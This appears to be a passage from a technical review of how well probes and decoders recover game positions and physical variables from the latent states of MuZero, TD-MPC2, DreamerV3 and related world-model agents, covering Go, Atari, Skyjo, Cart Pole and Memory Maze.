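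Before training, the encoder mapped all states to nearly the same point. By the end of training, the grid of states had become a curved sheet, stretched in some parts and compressed in others, but still recognizable as a grid. MuZero had therefore largely kept both position and velocity, although its loss has no term for either.

The test was easy, however. The encoder received the position and velocity as numbers rather than as an image, so it only had to preserve them. The latent state also had little room for anything else. Min-max normalization sets the smallest of its four numbers to 0 and the largest to 1, which leaves two free, the same as the number of variables in the game. There is no probe score, so the size of the error in the compressed parts is unknown.

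In the true grid, states with low and high values are often neighbours, because a car that is slightly too slow to reach the flag has to roll back and try again. The encoder moved these neighbours far apart, with low values on one side of the latent space and high values on the other. *Visualizing MuZero Models* interprets this as the encoder grouping states that are a few steps apart in the game. In Mountain Car, this can't be distinguished from sorting states by value, because the game has one starting region and one goal, so states a few steps apart also have similar values. Either way, the sheet is so curved that a linear probe for position could do badly even if the encoder had lost no information.

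Two additional losses reduced the separation described earlier between the encoded and unrolled traces of the same episode. One pulled each unrolled state towards the encoded state, much like EfficientZero's consistency loss, and the other decoded the unrolled state back into position and velocity. The first worked better. With it, the four-number agent still solved the task when it received a real observation only once every 200 steps, while the other agents' results had begun to deteriorate when observations were more than ten steps apart. This comes from a single repetition, but it suggests that the unrolled states can retain what the policy needs for far longer than the three steps used in training.

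### Stones, ghosts and a missing ball

Guei and colleagues trained MuZero agents with decoders on 9x9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15x15 board) and three Atari games. The agents were small, with two or three residual blocks per network, compared with 16 in the original MuZero. Guei and colleagues then ran recorded games from early and late in training through the final networks. The early games contain situations that the final agent rarely encounters.

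| Game | Encoded states, recent play | Encoded states, early play | Unrolled states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | stones accurate | some blurry stones in the wrong places | accurate for a few steps, blurry by 20 |
| Gomoku | mostly accurate, with some blurry false stones | some blurry stones in the wrong places | accurate for a few steps, blurry by 20 |
| Breakout | outlines correct, ball missing | bricks blurry or missing | score, paddle and blocks can blur |
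| Ms. Pacman | maze correct, moving objects blurred | ghosts blurry or missing | score, Pacman and ghosts can blur |
| Pong | ball visible but blurred | ball blurry or missing | score and ball can blur |

The latent state probably contains some information about the ball's position, even though the ball is missing from the decoded Breakout screens. MuZero computes its policy, value and whole search tree from $s_t$, with no other access to the screen, and the agent's average of 359 points would hardly be possible without that information. The decoder most likely failed to extract the ball because drawing it would have reduced the pixel error very little. A probe trained on the ball's coordinates would not have that problem.

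The poor results on early play could have at least two causes. The encoder may not record every stone in unfamiliar positions, or the decoder may be inaccurate on latent states unlike those it was trained on. Refitting a decoder on early games, with the agent frozen, would distinguish between these causes.

### Unrolling for 20 steps and for whole games

Guei and colleagues decoded unrolled states at $k=1$, 5, 10 and 20. In the board games, the stones were clear at first but blurred as $k$ approached 20. In Atari, errors accumulated faster, mostly in small and moving objects.

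Guei and colleagues also encoded only the first observation of a game and unrolled the dynamics network along the recorded actions to the end. They used PCA to compare the decoded observations with the true ones. The decoded sequence stayed close to the true one throughout the game in Go and Gomoku, but not in Atari. Atari states unrolled for only five steps did stay close, and they suggest that the training unroll length, $K=5$, may be the reason.

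That cannot be the whole explanation, because the board-game agents also trained with $K=5$. Guei and colleagues point to visual complexity as another factor, and boards are easier to draw than Atari screens. The recorded actions also reveal more about the state in Gomoku than in Pong. In Gomoku, stones never move or disappear, so the list of moves determines the entire board. A dynamics network that adds a stone for every action it receives makes no mistakes, and a probe given only the actions would do just as well. In Pong, the actions provide a lot of information about the agent's own paddle but much less about the ball.

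Go is the more informative of the two board games because a captured stone leaves the board without any action specifying its position. A good test would therefore score captured points separately. The published decodings do not, but one result hints that captures are difficult. When Guei and colleagues gave the decoder a weight below 1, misplaced stones appeared in a ko, a situation where two alternating captures would repeat the same position. This happened in encoded states, before any unrolling.

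The persistence baseline, which copies the old board, is also very strong in board games. Five moves in 9x9 Go fill at most five of the 81 points, so the copy is about 94 per cent correct if there are no captures. In Gomoku, it is still 91 per cent correct after 20 moves. A decoded board can therefore look accurate even if the dynamics network has predicted none of the new stones.

Guei and colleagues also measured average errors over 500 recent and 500 early games. The errors generally grew as the model unrolled further, but less in board games than in Atari games. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, the errors levelled off after about 100 steps, which Guei and colleagues take as a sign that the model may stop errors from growing indefinitely. But the pixel error also levels off when the model's predicted states no longer match the game at all and the decoder draws an average screen.

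The agents' playing strength is consistent with the difference between board games and Atari. Larger searches rely on states that the model has unrolled further. More simulations kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, but scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues found a milder effect in the original MuZero, whose Atari scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations while its Go play continued to benefit from longer searches.

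### What a jointly trained decoder can prove

Training a decoder together with the agent may have caused the latent state to keep the board. Guei and colleagues varied the decoder's weight, which gives some idea of the size of this effect. In Go, the decoded boards were clear at every weight from 0.1 to 2, apart from the trouble with ko. If a tenth of the usual weight is enough, the latent state may well keep the board at zero too. In Breakout, the decoded screens were mostly wrong at weights of 1 and 15 and much better at 25 and 35. Adding the consistency loss also made them much clearer.

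The Breakout result may mean that only a heavily weighted decoder makes the latent state encode the screen. Alternatively, the latent state may have already encoded the screen at low weights, but the decoder learned too slowly to recover it, since a lower weight also shrinks the decoder's updates. Joint training cannot separate these explanations, but they could be tested by freezing the agents trained at low weights and fitting new decoders to them.

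The comparison of playing strength is too coarse to show whether a decoder improves play. The Go agent gained 89 Elo points with a decoder, which corresponds to winning about 62 per cent of games. But ratings ranged from 919 to 1131 across eight combinations of decoder and consistency weights, with no clear trend, so 89 points is well within the variation between training runs. The scores were also close in Gomoku (1049 against 1000) and Pong (19.7 against 20.1).

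With less data, a decoder can affect play more noticeably. Popovici's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero*, limited each agent to about 100,000 steps of play. In Ms. Pacman, the plain agent clearly outperformed the one trained with a decoder. The decoded Pong screens, each predicted one step ahead, also suggest the order in which features become recoverable. The score and boundary lines appeared first, followed by the paddles and ball, which still had visible artefacts at the end.

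### Decoders that cannot change the agent

Ye and colleagues avoided the problem by freezing EfficientZero before fitting a decoder. They tested one version of the agent trained with the consistency loss and one trained without it. The decoder reproduced the screen well from both versions' encoded states, but from states unrolled for one to five steps, it produced recognizable screens only for the version trained with the consistency loss.

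The result for encoded states may be the best evidence that an encoder of MuZero's type preserves the contents of the screen. The version without the consistency loss learned only from rewards, values and policies, and the decoder did not affect its training. The same test on an untrained copy is missing.

The failure on unrolled states is harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues describe their decoder as recovering the observation from $s_t$, which suggests that they fitted it on encoded states. If so, it could have failed on unrolled states either because they had lost information or because they represented the same information in different coordinates. Ye and colleagues also describe a shift between the two distributions of states. In their main comparison, the agent without the consistency loss still scored 237 in Breakout, against 30 for a human player, though it scored only 12 in a separate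 experiment. A decoder refitted on the unrolled states would show whether the screen was still recoverable.

The successful decodings are also limited evidence, because a recognizable screen after five steps is roughly what copying the old screen would produce. EfficientZero's dynamics network has a residual link that adds the old latent state to the new one, which makes the old screen easy to carry forward. Five steps are only 20 frames, and the walls and most of the blocks in a game like Breakout stay the same over that time. Ye and colleagues do not give a separate error for the ball or the paddle. The residual link cannot explain everything, however, because the version without the consistency loss has it too.

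Guei and colleagues found their unrolled decodings much clearer than those of Ye and colleagues, and suggest that their higher decoder weight may be the reason. But Ye and colleagues froze their agent, so no decoder weight could have affected it. The difference may therefore reflect what joint training adds to the latent states, although the agents also differed in other ways.

The closest equivalent for MuZero itself comes from *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, in which Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) trained agents on Procgen, a set of Atari-like games with automatically generated levels. To see what plain MuZero encodes, they attached a decoder behind a stop-gradient, so that training the decoder did not change the model. In two games, Chaser (a maze with enemies) and Climber (a platform game), they compared this agent with one whose decoder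 did train the model.

In Chaser, plain MuZero's encoded state contained the character's precise position, but the state unrolled for five steps did not. The agent trained with reconstruction could still predict the position after five steps, and it generally captured more fine detail, such as the locations of characters and enemies. Anand and colleagues call this difference somewhat surprising, because a value-equivalent model should keep what the task requires, including the character's position. They suggest that rewards alone may not be enough to learn even the relevant dynamics in games this varied.

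This is more direct evidence of a fault in MuZero's predictions than the EfficientZero comparison. The reconstruction-trained agent's decoder learned from every unrolled step, and the decoder behind the stop-gradient was a variant of the same set-up. If the stop-gradient decoder also trained on unrolled states, it acted as a refitted probe, and a change of coordinates alone is less likely to explain its failure.

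The two decoders had different losses, however. Plain MuZero's decoder minimized the mean squared error over all pixels. The other agent's decoder had an additional term for the pixel with the largest error, which Anand and colleagues introduced so that the decoder would also learn the parts that are hardest to draw. Some of the missing detail in plain MuZero's pictures may therefore be due to the decoder. This matters less for the character in Chaser, because the same plain decoder could locate it in the encoded state.

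Better image reconstruction also did not always come with better play. In Climber, training MuZero to reconstruct the screen raised its score from 0.42 to 0.76, where 1 is the maximum. On new levels of Chaser, MuZero scored 0.24 both with and without reconstruction. Two agents that predicted their own future latent states or encodings, without any reconstruction, reached 0.89 in Chaser.

### Illegal moves inside the search tree

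The policy network provides indirect evidence, without a decoder, that the latent state contains some information about the board. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, MuZero can search without checking legality beyond the root because the network quickly learns not to predict actions that never occur in its training games. To avoid occupied points, the policy needs some information about which points are occupied, and inside the tree it can get this only from the unrolled state.

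The training targets encourage this directly. At every unrolled step, the policy's target comes from a search at the corresponding real position, where MuZero excludes illegal moves, so an occupied point always has a target of exactly zero. A bad move on an empty point also has a target close to zero, so the loss requires the network to distinguish occupied points from bad moves on empty ones mainly where it would otherwise give a move high probability.

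A point filled during the unroll is therefore a good test of whether the dynamics network tracks the stones. Suppose the search simulates Black playing on a point that both players want. Before the move, the policy would have given White a high probability of playing there too. If that probability drops to almost zero after the move, the dynamics network must have recorded the new stone. Captures allow the opposite test, because the emptied points become playable again.

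A researcher could measure this by summing the probability the policy gives to illegal moves at each $k$. For comparison, a policy that spread its probability evenly over a 9x9 board with 40 stones would put 49 per cent of it on occupied points. A low total would be good evidence of occupancy but not of colour, since a stone of either colour makes a point unavailable.

MuZero's search does not always avoid illegal moves. Guei and colleagues decoded a search tree from Gomoku and found a node where MuZero had placed a stone on an occupied point. The decoded board was blurry there, as it was at nodes past the end of the game, while the boards at legal positions were accurate. The blurriness suggests that the network was unfamiliar with such states and did not represent the illegal board precisely.

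The same tree also contains evidence about who won. In one branch, Black had already won, but the search kept going until White also completed a row of five. The predicted value still favoured Black. Across 500 games, values remained accurate for about ten steps beyond the end. The unrolled state must therefore retain the winner, even when later stones make the board look like a win for the other side. MuZero's training also encourages this, because Schrittwieser and colleagues treated finished games as states that never change.

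### A linear probe on a card game

In *SkyNet*, Haile (2026) trained a plain MuZero on the card game Skyjo and applied a conventional linear probe to it. Each Skyjo player has a grid of 12 cards, most of them face down at first, and the lowest total wins. The plain agent was a baseline for SkyNet, a variant that also learns to predict the winner and the players' ranks. Haile recorded 44,179 decisions from 150 games, froze the agents and fitted ridge regressions to their 512-number encoded states with five-fold cross-validation.

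| Variable | Visible to the player? | $R^2$, plain MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Number of face-down cards | yes | 0.75 |
| Cards left in the deck | yes | 0.71 to 0.77 |
| Sum of the visible cards | yes | 0.48 |
| Sum of the player's hidden cards | no | not above 0 |
| Sum of the opponent's hidden cards | no | not above 0 |
| True score advantage | no | −1.06 |

(The range for the deck covers plain MuZero and two versions of SkyNet's latent state.)

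The score of 0.48 for the visible cards is surprisingly low. Their sum counts towards the final result, so representing it should help the agent. The agent receives the value of each visible card as input, and because a sum is linear, a linear probe on suitably coded input could recover it exactly. The encoder has either made the sum harder to read linearly or discarded part of it. A nonlinear probe would help distinguish between these two explanations.

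Haile concludes that plain MuZero discards hidden information that SkyNet retains. But SkyNet's scores for the hidden sums are only slightly positive, at 0.08 for the player's own cards and 0.17 for the opponent's. They also appear only after the network adds information about which player's perspective it is using. Plain MuZero's negative scores are suspicious too, because the number of hidden cards is a good predictor of their sum.

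The average card in Skyjo is worth about 5.1 points, so ten hidden cards have an expected sum of 51 and two have an expected sum of 10. If the number of hidden cards is spread evenly between 0 and 10, knowing it exactly predicts their sum with an $R^2$ of about 0.74. If a probe can recover that number from the latent state with an $R^2$ of 0.75, it should then be possible to predict the sum with an $R^2$ of around 0.55. This assumes the count covers only the player's own cards, but a count for both players should still help.

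Overfitting is a plausible explanation for the negative scores. The training examples are not independent, because a card can stay hidden for many decisions in a row. Each training set has only 120 games, so the probe can learn which games had unusually high hidden cards and then fail on new ones. If the roughly 35,000 examples were independent, a probe with 512 inputs trained on shuffled labels should score about −0.01. The count of face-down cards is less prone to this problem, since the player can see it at every step. The scores for visible variables are therefore credible. The negative scores show only that this probe failed, so SkyNet's −0.33 for the true score advantage is hardly better evidence of hidden knowledge than MuZero's −1.06.

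Haile probed only encoded states, so the experiment does not test MuZero's dynamics network. No comparable linear probe has turned up for the original EfficientZero, or for MuZero in Go or Atari. The closest substitutes are the measurements of positions and velocities in TD-MPC2.

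## Positions and velocities in control tasks: TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3

The most complete measurements of positions and velocities come from Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, who trained TD-MPC2, DreamerV3 and LeWM themselves and tested the encoders and dynamics networks separately. LeWM is the simplest of the three. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains it with only two loss terms. One penalizes errors in predicting the next latent state, and the other keeps the latent states close to a Gaussian distribution so that they cannot all collapse to the same point. LeWM learns from neither rewards nor reconstruction, which makes it a useful contrast to the other two.

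### Three tasks and 72 models

| Task | Variables to recover | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | sine and cosine of the angle, angular velocity | swing the pole upright and balance it |
| Cart Pole | cart position, sine and cosine of the pole's angle, both velocities | swing the pole upright by moving the cart |
| Reacher | two joint angles, two joint velocities, offset of the target in two directions | bring the fingertip to a small target |

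In this version of Cart Pole, the pole starts hanging down, so the agent has to build momentum before it can balance the pole.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained every model on every task from the true physical state and, separately, from camera images. They used four random seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 learned from their own play for up to a million steps. LeWM learned from 2,000 recorded episodes, half of them random and half played by a trained TD-MPC2. The image versions of TD-MPC2 and LeWM receive three frames at a time. DreamerV3 receives one frame at a time and relies on its recurrent memory for information from earlier frames.

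Models that receive the true state are mainly a reference, since their input includes the velocities that image encoders have to estimate. Velocities affect later rewards in all three tasks, so value equivalence predicts that TD-MPC2 will represent them.

### Decoding error and latent rollout consistency

The encoder scores use the shuffled-label control described earlier. For each variable, the normalized decoding error is

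$$\epsilon=100\times\frac{\text{mean absolute error of the model's probe}}{\text{mean absolute error of the control}}.$$

An error of 100 per cent is therefore about as bad as a constant guess. If the probe's errors have the same shape of distribution as the variable, an error of $\epsilon$ per cent corresponds to an $R^2$ of roughly $1-(\epsilon/100)^2$, so 11 per cent gives about 0.99 and 1 per cent gives 0.9999. The normalized error is the better measure here because a tenfold difference in precision barely changes $R^2$.

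For the dynamics network, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider introduced latent rollout consistency (LRC). They encode the start of each test episode, apply the dynamics network $k$ times with the recorded actions, and compare the result with the encoded state of what really happened. With $e$ numbering the episodes and $\bar s_k$ the average encoded state at step $k$,

$$\mathrm{LRC}(k)=1-\frac{\sum_e\lVert s_{e,k}-s_{e,k}^{(k)}\rVert^2}{\sum_e\lVert s_{e,k}-\bar s_k\rVert^2}.$$

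The score is the average $R^2$ across the latent numbers, weighted by each number's variance, which equals the fraction of the encoded state's total variance that the prediction explains. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the prediction is no better than always predicting the average encoded state.

LRC is easy to compute because it needs no true values or probe, but it does not measure what the latent state contains. Suppose a latent state has two numbers, an angle with a variance of 9 and a velocity with a variance of 1. A dynamics network that predicts the angle perfectly but always predicts the average velocity has an LRC of $1-1/10=0.9$, even though its predictions carry no information about changes in velocity. If the encoder leaves velocity out of the latent state, LRC can be even higher.

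The LRC can also be low when no information has been lost. In the earlier comparison of reused and refitted probes, the latent state that turned by an extra 10 degrees per step has an LRC of $2\cos 50°-1=0.29$ after five steps. A low LRC means only that the unrolled and encoded states differ, and further tests are needed to determine whether the difference matters.

### Perfect probes with wrong dynamics

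Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider checked what each measure detects by breaking a planner in known ways, without using a learned model. On Cart Pole, the planner used the true physics to simulate 50 random sequences of ten actions (left, right or nothing), with each action held for five steps. It then carried out the first action of the sequence that came closest to an upright pole and a centred cart, and planned again.

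They tested three set-ups, each with 15 levels of noise and three runs per level:

- The planner received the true state, and the noise went into the simulated transitions.
- The planner received a scrambled but invertible version of the state, with the same noise in the transitions.
- The planner received the scrambled state and had exact transitions, but the noise went into the step that unscrambled it.

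Noisy transitions lower the reward, but a probe still recovers the true state perfectly. The same happens with the scrambled state, except that the probe must be nonlinear.

LRC, which they measured after 30 steps, does detect the faulty transitions. Suppose the noise at each step is a tenth of a variable's standard deviation and errors simply add up. After 30 steps, the error variance is $30\times0.01=0.3$ of the variable's own variance, which gives an LRC of about 0.7. Doubling the noise lowers the LRC to $1-30\times0.04=-0.2$. In Cart Pole, LRC should fall faster than this, because an error in velocity keeps changing the position.

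When the noise was in the encoder, both the probe scores and LRC fell. A low LRC alone is therefore not enough to tell which network is at fault, but a low LRC with good probe scores suggests that the fault is in the dynamics network.

### What the encoders kept

In most conditions, probes on the encoded states recovered positions and angles with a normalized error between 0 and 7 per cent. For an angle spread evenly around the circle, 7 per cent is about 6 degrees. Velocities were harder to recover, with errors mostly between 3 and 22 per cent. Both were harder to recover from images than from true states.

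On Cart Pole, the velocity errors of the models trained on the true state were 0.7 per cent for LeWM, 1.2 for TD-MPC2 and 2.3 for DreamerV3. When the models were trained on images, the errors were 10.2, 11.5 and 9.5 per cent. These image errors are within two percentage points of each other even though the three models learn from very different losses, so the difficulty probably lies more in estimating velocity from a few small images than in any particular loss.

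These are still good scores by ordinary standards, since even an error of 22 per cent corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.95. Although TD-MPC2 has no decoder, its image encoder preserves positions well and velocities fairly well. This is the clearest evidence so far that an agent trained much like EfficientZero can keep named physical variables in its latent state without a reconstruction loss.

### High reward with poor predictions

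The results change once the dynamics networks run on their own. The table gives LRC after ten steps on Cart Pole, along with the reward (maximum 1,000). Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured everything except the image rewards of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. Those come from *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026), in which the same research group trained the same agents with their default settings.

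| Model | LRC, true state | LRC, images | Reward, true state | Reward, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 871 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 878 | 894 |
| LeWM | 1.00 | 0.97 | 757 | 151 |

Accurate predictions did not reliably go with high reward. TD-MPC2 performed as well from images as from the true state, although its predictions ten steps ahead were far less accurate from images. LeWM predicted well from images over the same number of steps but failed the task.

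Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude in their abstract that none of the models solves its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. This fits the results for images but is too strong for true states, because the LeWM in the table's "true state" columns solved Cart Pole with an LRC of 0.999 after 30 steps. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 still had LRCs of 0.83 and 0.82 at that point.

They also reused the frozen probes on states unrolled for 30 steps and mapped the errors over the possible states of Cart Pole. The errors were largest where the cart or pole was moving fast. They did not refit the probes on unrolled states, so some of the error could come from a change of coordinates. TD-MPC2's loss discourages such a change only over the few steps unrolled in training.

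In a retrieval test, Schmidt and colleagues unrolled each model for one second of simulated time (25 frames in Pendulum and Reacher, 50 in Cart Pole) and checked whether the unrolled state was closer to the correct encoded state than to those of 512 other observations. On average across the three tasks, the correct state was closest 53 per cent of the time for DreamerV3 and 12 per cent for TD-MPC2, compared with about 0.2 per cent by chance. TD-MPC2's unrolled states therefore contain some information about the future, even though its average LRC after the same number of frames was only 0.16.

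The scores may also be low because the test episodes were unfamiliar. They come from random play, while TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 played well for much of their training. LeWM was trained on random episodes, which gives it an unfair advantage in the LRC columns. But the state-trained versions of TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 were tested on the same random actions and predicted their effects much better, so unfamiliar actions cannot explain the whole drop.

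TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 can play well with such a model because neither needs an accurate forecast 30 steps ahead to choose its next action. By default, TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead and uses a value estimate for everything after that. It then acts, receives a new image and plans again. DreamerV3 doesn't unroll its model at all when it acts. The planner in the noise experiment simulated 50 steps without a value estimate, so errors in the dynamics probably hurt it more than they would hurt TD-MPC2.

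LeWM has no value estimate either. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's planner for it used a reused, frozen probe network to decode the physical state from every predicted latent state, then compared the result with the goal. The planner's success therefore depends on the probe working on predicted states, whereas TD-MPC2 does not need a probe to plan.

### Supplying and removing velocity

If velocities are hard to estimate from images, supplying them should improve the predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested this on Cart Pole by training models from scratch with the true velocities of the cart and pole added to the image encoder's input. The models received velocities only with real observations, which in the LRC test come only at the start. After that, the dynamics network had to update the velocities itself.

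When versions of TD-MPC2 and LeWM were trained with a single frame instead of three, the probe failed to recover speed, as expected, because one still image contains no information about it.

| Model and images | Velocity error, images only | Velocity error, velocity supplied | LRC after 10 steps, images only | LRC after 10 steps, velocity supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, three frames | 11.5% | 1.9% | 0.30 | 0.81 |
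| TD-MPC2, one frame | 130.6% | 1.8% | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| LeWM, three frames | 10.2% | 1.3% | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| LeWM, one frame | 130.4% | 1.3% | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| DreamerV3 | 9.5% | 8.1% | 0.64 | 0.38 |

An error of 130 per cent is worse than a constant guess, probably because the probe overfits. With 512 inputs, it can find patterns in the training episodes that do not hold in new ones, while the control makes nearly constant predictions. The one-frame result also confirms that the probes recover velocity only when the input makes that possible.

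Supplying velocity to TD-MPC2 closed about three quarters of the gap in ten-step LRC between three-frame images and the true state, but the gain did not last. After 30 steps, the one-frame version with velocity had an LRC of 0.05, compared with 0.83 for the version trained on the true state. The two encoded the starting velocity almost equally well (1.8 and 1.2 per cent error), so something else must go wrong as the image-based model unrolls. TD-MPC2's reward hardly depended on these differences, and the one-frame version with velocity earned 865.

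The one-frame results also confirm that LRC is a poor indicator of what a state contains. Removing two of the three frames eliminated TD-MPC2's velocity information but lowered its LRC only from 0.30 to 0.28. LeWM's LRC stayed at 0.79 even though velocity could not be recovered from its states.

DreamerV3 did not benefit from the intervention. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider report that its LRC fell from 0.64 to 0.38 and that its reward also dropped, although they describe the intervention as having no effect on the model. They suggest that the cause may be a mismatch inside the RSSM, because the supplied velocity reaches the posterior but not the prior.

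DreamerV3 was given exact velocities, but its velocity decoding error fell only from 9.5 to 8.1 per cent, so it did not store them precisely. The experiment therefore seems not to have really tested the effect of better velocity information. DreamerV3's training losses may explain the imprecision. In the set-up as described, the decoder still reconstructs only the image, and another loss term makes the posterior easier to predict from memory. Adding the velocities to the reconstruction target would test this explanation directly.

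### Scrambling the state

Image-based models predicted less well than state-based ones, even when velocities were supplied. Images also differ from physical states in that a pole's angle affects thousands of pixels in a complicated, nonlinear way. To isolate this difficulty, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the images with a scrambled version of Cart Pole's five state variables.

The scrambling network has zero to three layers. Each layer multiplies the five numbers by a fixed 5 by 5 matrix, and between layers the network divides every negative number by five. Both operations can be reversed exactly, and the researchers rejected matrices that were nearly non-invertible. The encoder therefore receives all the information about the state, including velocities, at every depth. A single layer is a linear map, so the scrambling is nonlinear only with two or three layers.

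They trained all three models on the scrambled states but concentrated on LeWM because its loss comes closest to measuring only the accuracy of the latent dynamics. LeWM solved the task with zero or one scrambling layer but failed with two or more, when the scrambling became nonlinear. Its LRC after ten steps declined along with the reward.

| LeWM's input | Position error | Task solved? |
|---|---|---|
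| Scrambled state, one layer | about 0.5% | yes |
| Images | slightly above 1% | no |
| Scrambled state, two layers | above 1.5% | no |

All three position errors are tiny and would correspond to an $R^2$ above 0.999, so all three encoders would look excellent on probe scores alone. Half a percentage point of position error seems unlikely to determine whether the agent succeeds or fails. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also observed that the unrolled predictions went wrong early and badly with more than one layer, which fits a problem in the dynamics better than one in the encoder.

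Scrambled inputs do not seem to make this failure inevitable. Schmidt and colleagues extended a similar test to five layers using world2vec, a model they designed for accurate latent dynamics. They scrambled only the positions and angles, so the model had to infer velocities from three successive observations. One-step baselines modelled on LeWM collapsed from two layers on. The better of two world2vec versions kept an LRC above 0.75 at five layers, and both still solved Cart Pole.

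### Training over more steps

Two changes set world2vec apart from its baselines. Its dynamics network predicts how fast the latent state is changing instead of predicting the next state outright, and it trains on unrolls of 10 to 40 steps. The number of steps matters a great deal for predictions, as a comparison of otherwise similar versions shows. Here LRC is measured one second ahead, and the state $R^2$ comes from probes on the encoded states:

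| Task | LRC, trained on 1 step | LRC, trained on 20 steps | State $R^2$, 1 step | State $R^2$, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Reacher | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Cart Pole | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Longer training improved both the predictions and the probe scores on Reacher. On Cart Pole, the predictions went from useless to good, but the probe recovered no more of the physical state than before. The model had learned to predict its own latent state, yet the probe still couldn't recover most of the variance in the physical variables.

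Accurate predictions do not guarantee good control. When Schmidt and colleagues trained LeWM on random play in Reacher, it had an LRC of 0.95 one second ahead on random test episodes, but reached only 15 per cent of goals 25 steps away. When trained on its original dataset, LeWM had an LRC of 0 on the same episodes but reached 82 per cent of goals. The training data evidently mattered more for control than accuracy on random play.

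### TD-MPC2 against a memorizer

In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked whether TD-MPC2's predictions are any better than looking up similar past experience. They trained 35 models on Pendulum, five seeds for each of seven settings. The input was the true state, which a fixed random network had expanded from three numbers to 32. They fitted a linear map on separate, unusually fast states to translate the latent states back into these 32 numbers.

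The memorizer finds the recorded observation most similar to the current one, returns what followed it, and repeats this at every step. The score compares the predicted path with the true one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 matches the error of assuming that the pendulum never moves. The underlying measure, the Fréchet distance, allows one path to run faster or slower than the other, so it forgives a model that gets the motion right but the timing wrong. With TD-MPC2's standard settings, the average scores were:

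| Steps ahead | TD-MPC2 | Memorizer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| 25 | −0.01 | −0.61 |

At ten steps, TD-MPC2 beat the memorizer significantly in six of the seven settings, which is good evidence that it has learned something general about the pendulum's motion. At 25 steps, it did much better than the memorizer but no better than assuming no motion, so Francisco and colleagues certify nothing at that distance.

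To give the scores a scale, the paper compares them with those of the real simulator run with the wrong physical constants. At ten steps, TD-MPC2 scored about the same as simulators with damping or motor strength wrong by a factor of up to 1.65, or gravity by up to 2.7. The paper warns against reading this as the fraction of the physics that the model has learned, but the comparison suggests that 0.58 is a mediocre score.

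The settings included different training unroll lengths. Models trained on unrolls of one, three and five steps scored −0.42, −0.01 and 0.07 on 25-step forecasts, with standard errors of about 0.1. Longer training unrolls did not improve five- and ten-step forecasts. The range is much smaller than world2vec's, but the result for long forecasts agrees with world2vec's and comes from TD-MPC2 itself.

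Francisco and colleagues also changed encoded states directly, unrolled them, and compared the change in the prediction with the change in the simulator. A model whose prediction did not respond at all would have an error of 1. TD-MPC2's error was 1.0 after five steps, 1.6 after ten and 2.1 after 25. Some of the error may come from the method, because the test used unusual states and the same linear map, but the results do not support the idea that TD-MPC2 has learned the pendulum's equations.

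The result is compatible with a broader argument about why long rollouts fail. In *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual explanation, compounding error, doesn't specify what kind of error compounds. They propose that world models tend to continue a movement without accounting for the forces behind it, and they measure how far each step of a rollout departs from a kinematic prediction, which is based on motion alone. A model with this weakness could encode positions and velocities accurately and still predict the wrong response to a push.

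### How much of this applies to MuZero

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider chose simple, deterministic tasks so that they could check every variable. They present their results as counterexamples to the idea that good control implies an accurate model, and do not claim that all latent world models fail in the same way. These methods have not been tested on games with chance events, hidden information or dozens of objects.

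TD-MPC2 also plans differently from MuZero, although the two are related. It has no tree search and plans fewer steps ahead, so it depends less on distant predictions. MuZero searches much deeper, so a model as inaccurate after ten steps as the image-based TD-MPC2 would probably harm its planning more.

The losses also differ. Plain MuZero has no consistency loss, so a low LRC would be unsurprising and would need a refitted probe to interpret. A low LRC would be more worrying in EfficientZero, which has one. The encoder results are safer to carry over, because MuZero's Atari encoder receives 32 frames and can draw on more information to estimate velocity than TD-MPC2's encoder, which receives three.

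## What Dreamer's recurrent state remembers

In the control tasks, the camera shows every variable except the velocities, which can be estimated from a few frames. Many environments hide much more. For example, which way an agent should turn now may depend on a corridor it left 200 steps ago that is no longer on screen. If a probe recovers that corridor from Dreamer's state, the information must have come through the recurrent memory $d_t$.

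*Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) notes that in an RSSM the current observation corrects only the stochastic part of the state, $z_t$, which the recurrent network receives at the next step. The recurrent state therefore never receives a detail that $z_t$ leaves out, and later updates can erase what it has received. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's control-task probes took the recurrent and stochastic parts together as one input, so they do not show how much the recurrent part contributed.

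### Memory Maze

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) contains the fullest measurements of Dreamer's memory. It introduced Memory Maze, a set of randomly generated 3D mazes. The agent sees a first-person view of 64 by 64 pixels, with a border in the colour of the object it must find next. Touching that object earns one point, and the border then changes to the colour of another object. The walls and objects stay in place for the whole episode, so an agent that remembers them can take the shortest path to each object instead of searching again.

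The mazes come in four sizes, from 9x9 with three objects and 1,000-step episodes to 15x15 with six objects and 4,000-step episodes.

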